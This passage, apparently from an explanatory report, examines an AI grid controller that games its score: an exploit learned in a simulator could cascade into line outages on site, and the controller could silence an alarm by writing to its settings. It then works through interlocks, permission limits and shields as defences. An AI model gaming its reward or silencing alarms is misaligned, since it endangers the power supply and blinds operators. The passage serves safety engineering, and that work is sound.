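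### From the simulator to the site

An exploit may depend on an error in the simulator. The three-line simulator lets the phase shifter jump from 0 to 24 MW in one step. If the real device moves by 1 MW a minute, it would take 20 minutes to relieve A. The exploit would then fail if the protection system disconnects a line after 15 minutes of overload.

An exploit that fails on site can do more damage than one that works in the simulator. After 15 minutes the phase shifter has reached 15 MW and A still carries 52.5 MW, so the protection system disconnects it. B then carries 70 MW and C carries 50 MW, which is 167% of C's rating. If C disconnects next, B has to carry all 120 MW against a limit of 90 MW. Unless someone reduces demand or starts local generation in time, B disconnects too and the town loses its supply.

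Other safeguards help more directly. *Assured autonomy* (2025) notes that power systems already have telemetry, alarms and protection logic, and recommends bringing AI components under the same discipline. An interlock, a device that blocks commands under set conditions, could stop any phase-shifter setting that overloads C, which would close off the route from the simulator on site. The controller might still try to keep the alarm silent, so a clean record on that site would be weak evidence of how it would behave on a grid without the interlock.

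The site may also have routes that the simulator lacks. If the controller can write to the alarm settings, it could silence the alarm without moving any power. Stix and colleagues recommend considering every action that each form of access makes possible, which here means listing every command the real equipment accepts.

Engineers can check some of this before letting the controller operate real equipment. They can connect real protection relays to a simulated grid, or give the controller live data and have it make recommendations that nobody carries out. Recommendations alone can't fully test relocation, because the controller never receives data on the results of its choices. For example, if it recommends opening A and nobody does, the alarm continues.

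### Patching the loophole or restricting the controller

A patch can be enough to fix a memorised quirk, but a controller that pursues the proxy needs a new score. That score may have gaps too, so engineers should also restrict what the controller can do.

Stix and colleagues recommend giving a system only the permissions its task requires. In the three-line grid, engineers could remove the controller's command for A's breaker and limit the phase shifter to 10 MW. C would then stay within its rating whatever the controller does, as long as all three lines are in service and demand is at most 130 MW.

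At a demand of 120 MW, the controller's best option becomes shifting 10 MW and generating 10 MW locally, which scores −10. The best legitimate mix without the restriction scores −6.7, so the restriction lowers the score by 3.3 points per step. The restriction works even if the score still leaves out C.

The same kind of repair is possible at the treatment plant. If the controller can't open the clean-water valve, its best option under continuous measurement is to treat the water continuously, even though the score is still based on concentration.

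A more flexible safeguard is a shield, a separate program that checks each command before it reaches the equipment. Shah and colleagues suggest shields as one protection against mistakes. A shield could calculate the flow on C and allow any setting that keeps C within its rating, so the controller could still use the full 13.3 MW of shift in the legitimate mix. Both the shield and the fixed limit depend on engineers knowing C's true rating. If the engineers believed it was 45 MW, they might allow a shift of up to 28 MW.

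A controller's failure to relocate its exploit is a weak reason to remove such restrictions. With the illustrative probabilities used earlier, an engineer who started at 50% would still put the chance of proxy pursuit at 25% after one negative result. Losing 3.3 points a step may be reasonable when the alternative is a damaged line.

Thapa and colleagues recommend limited, observable and reversible authority as the default for high-risk actions in critical infrastructure. The same default is also sensible during an open investigation. The 10 MW limit protects C from a quirk, a faulty score or an attacker who has changed the score, as long as neither the controller nor the attacker can change the limit.
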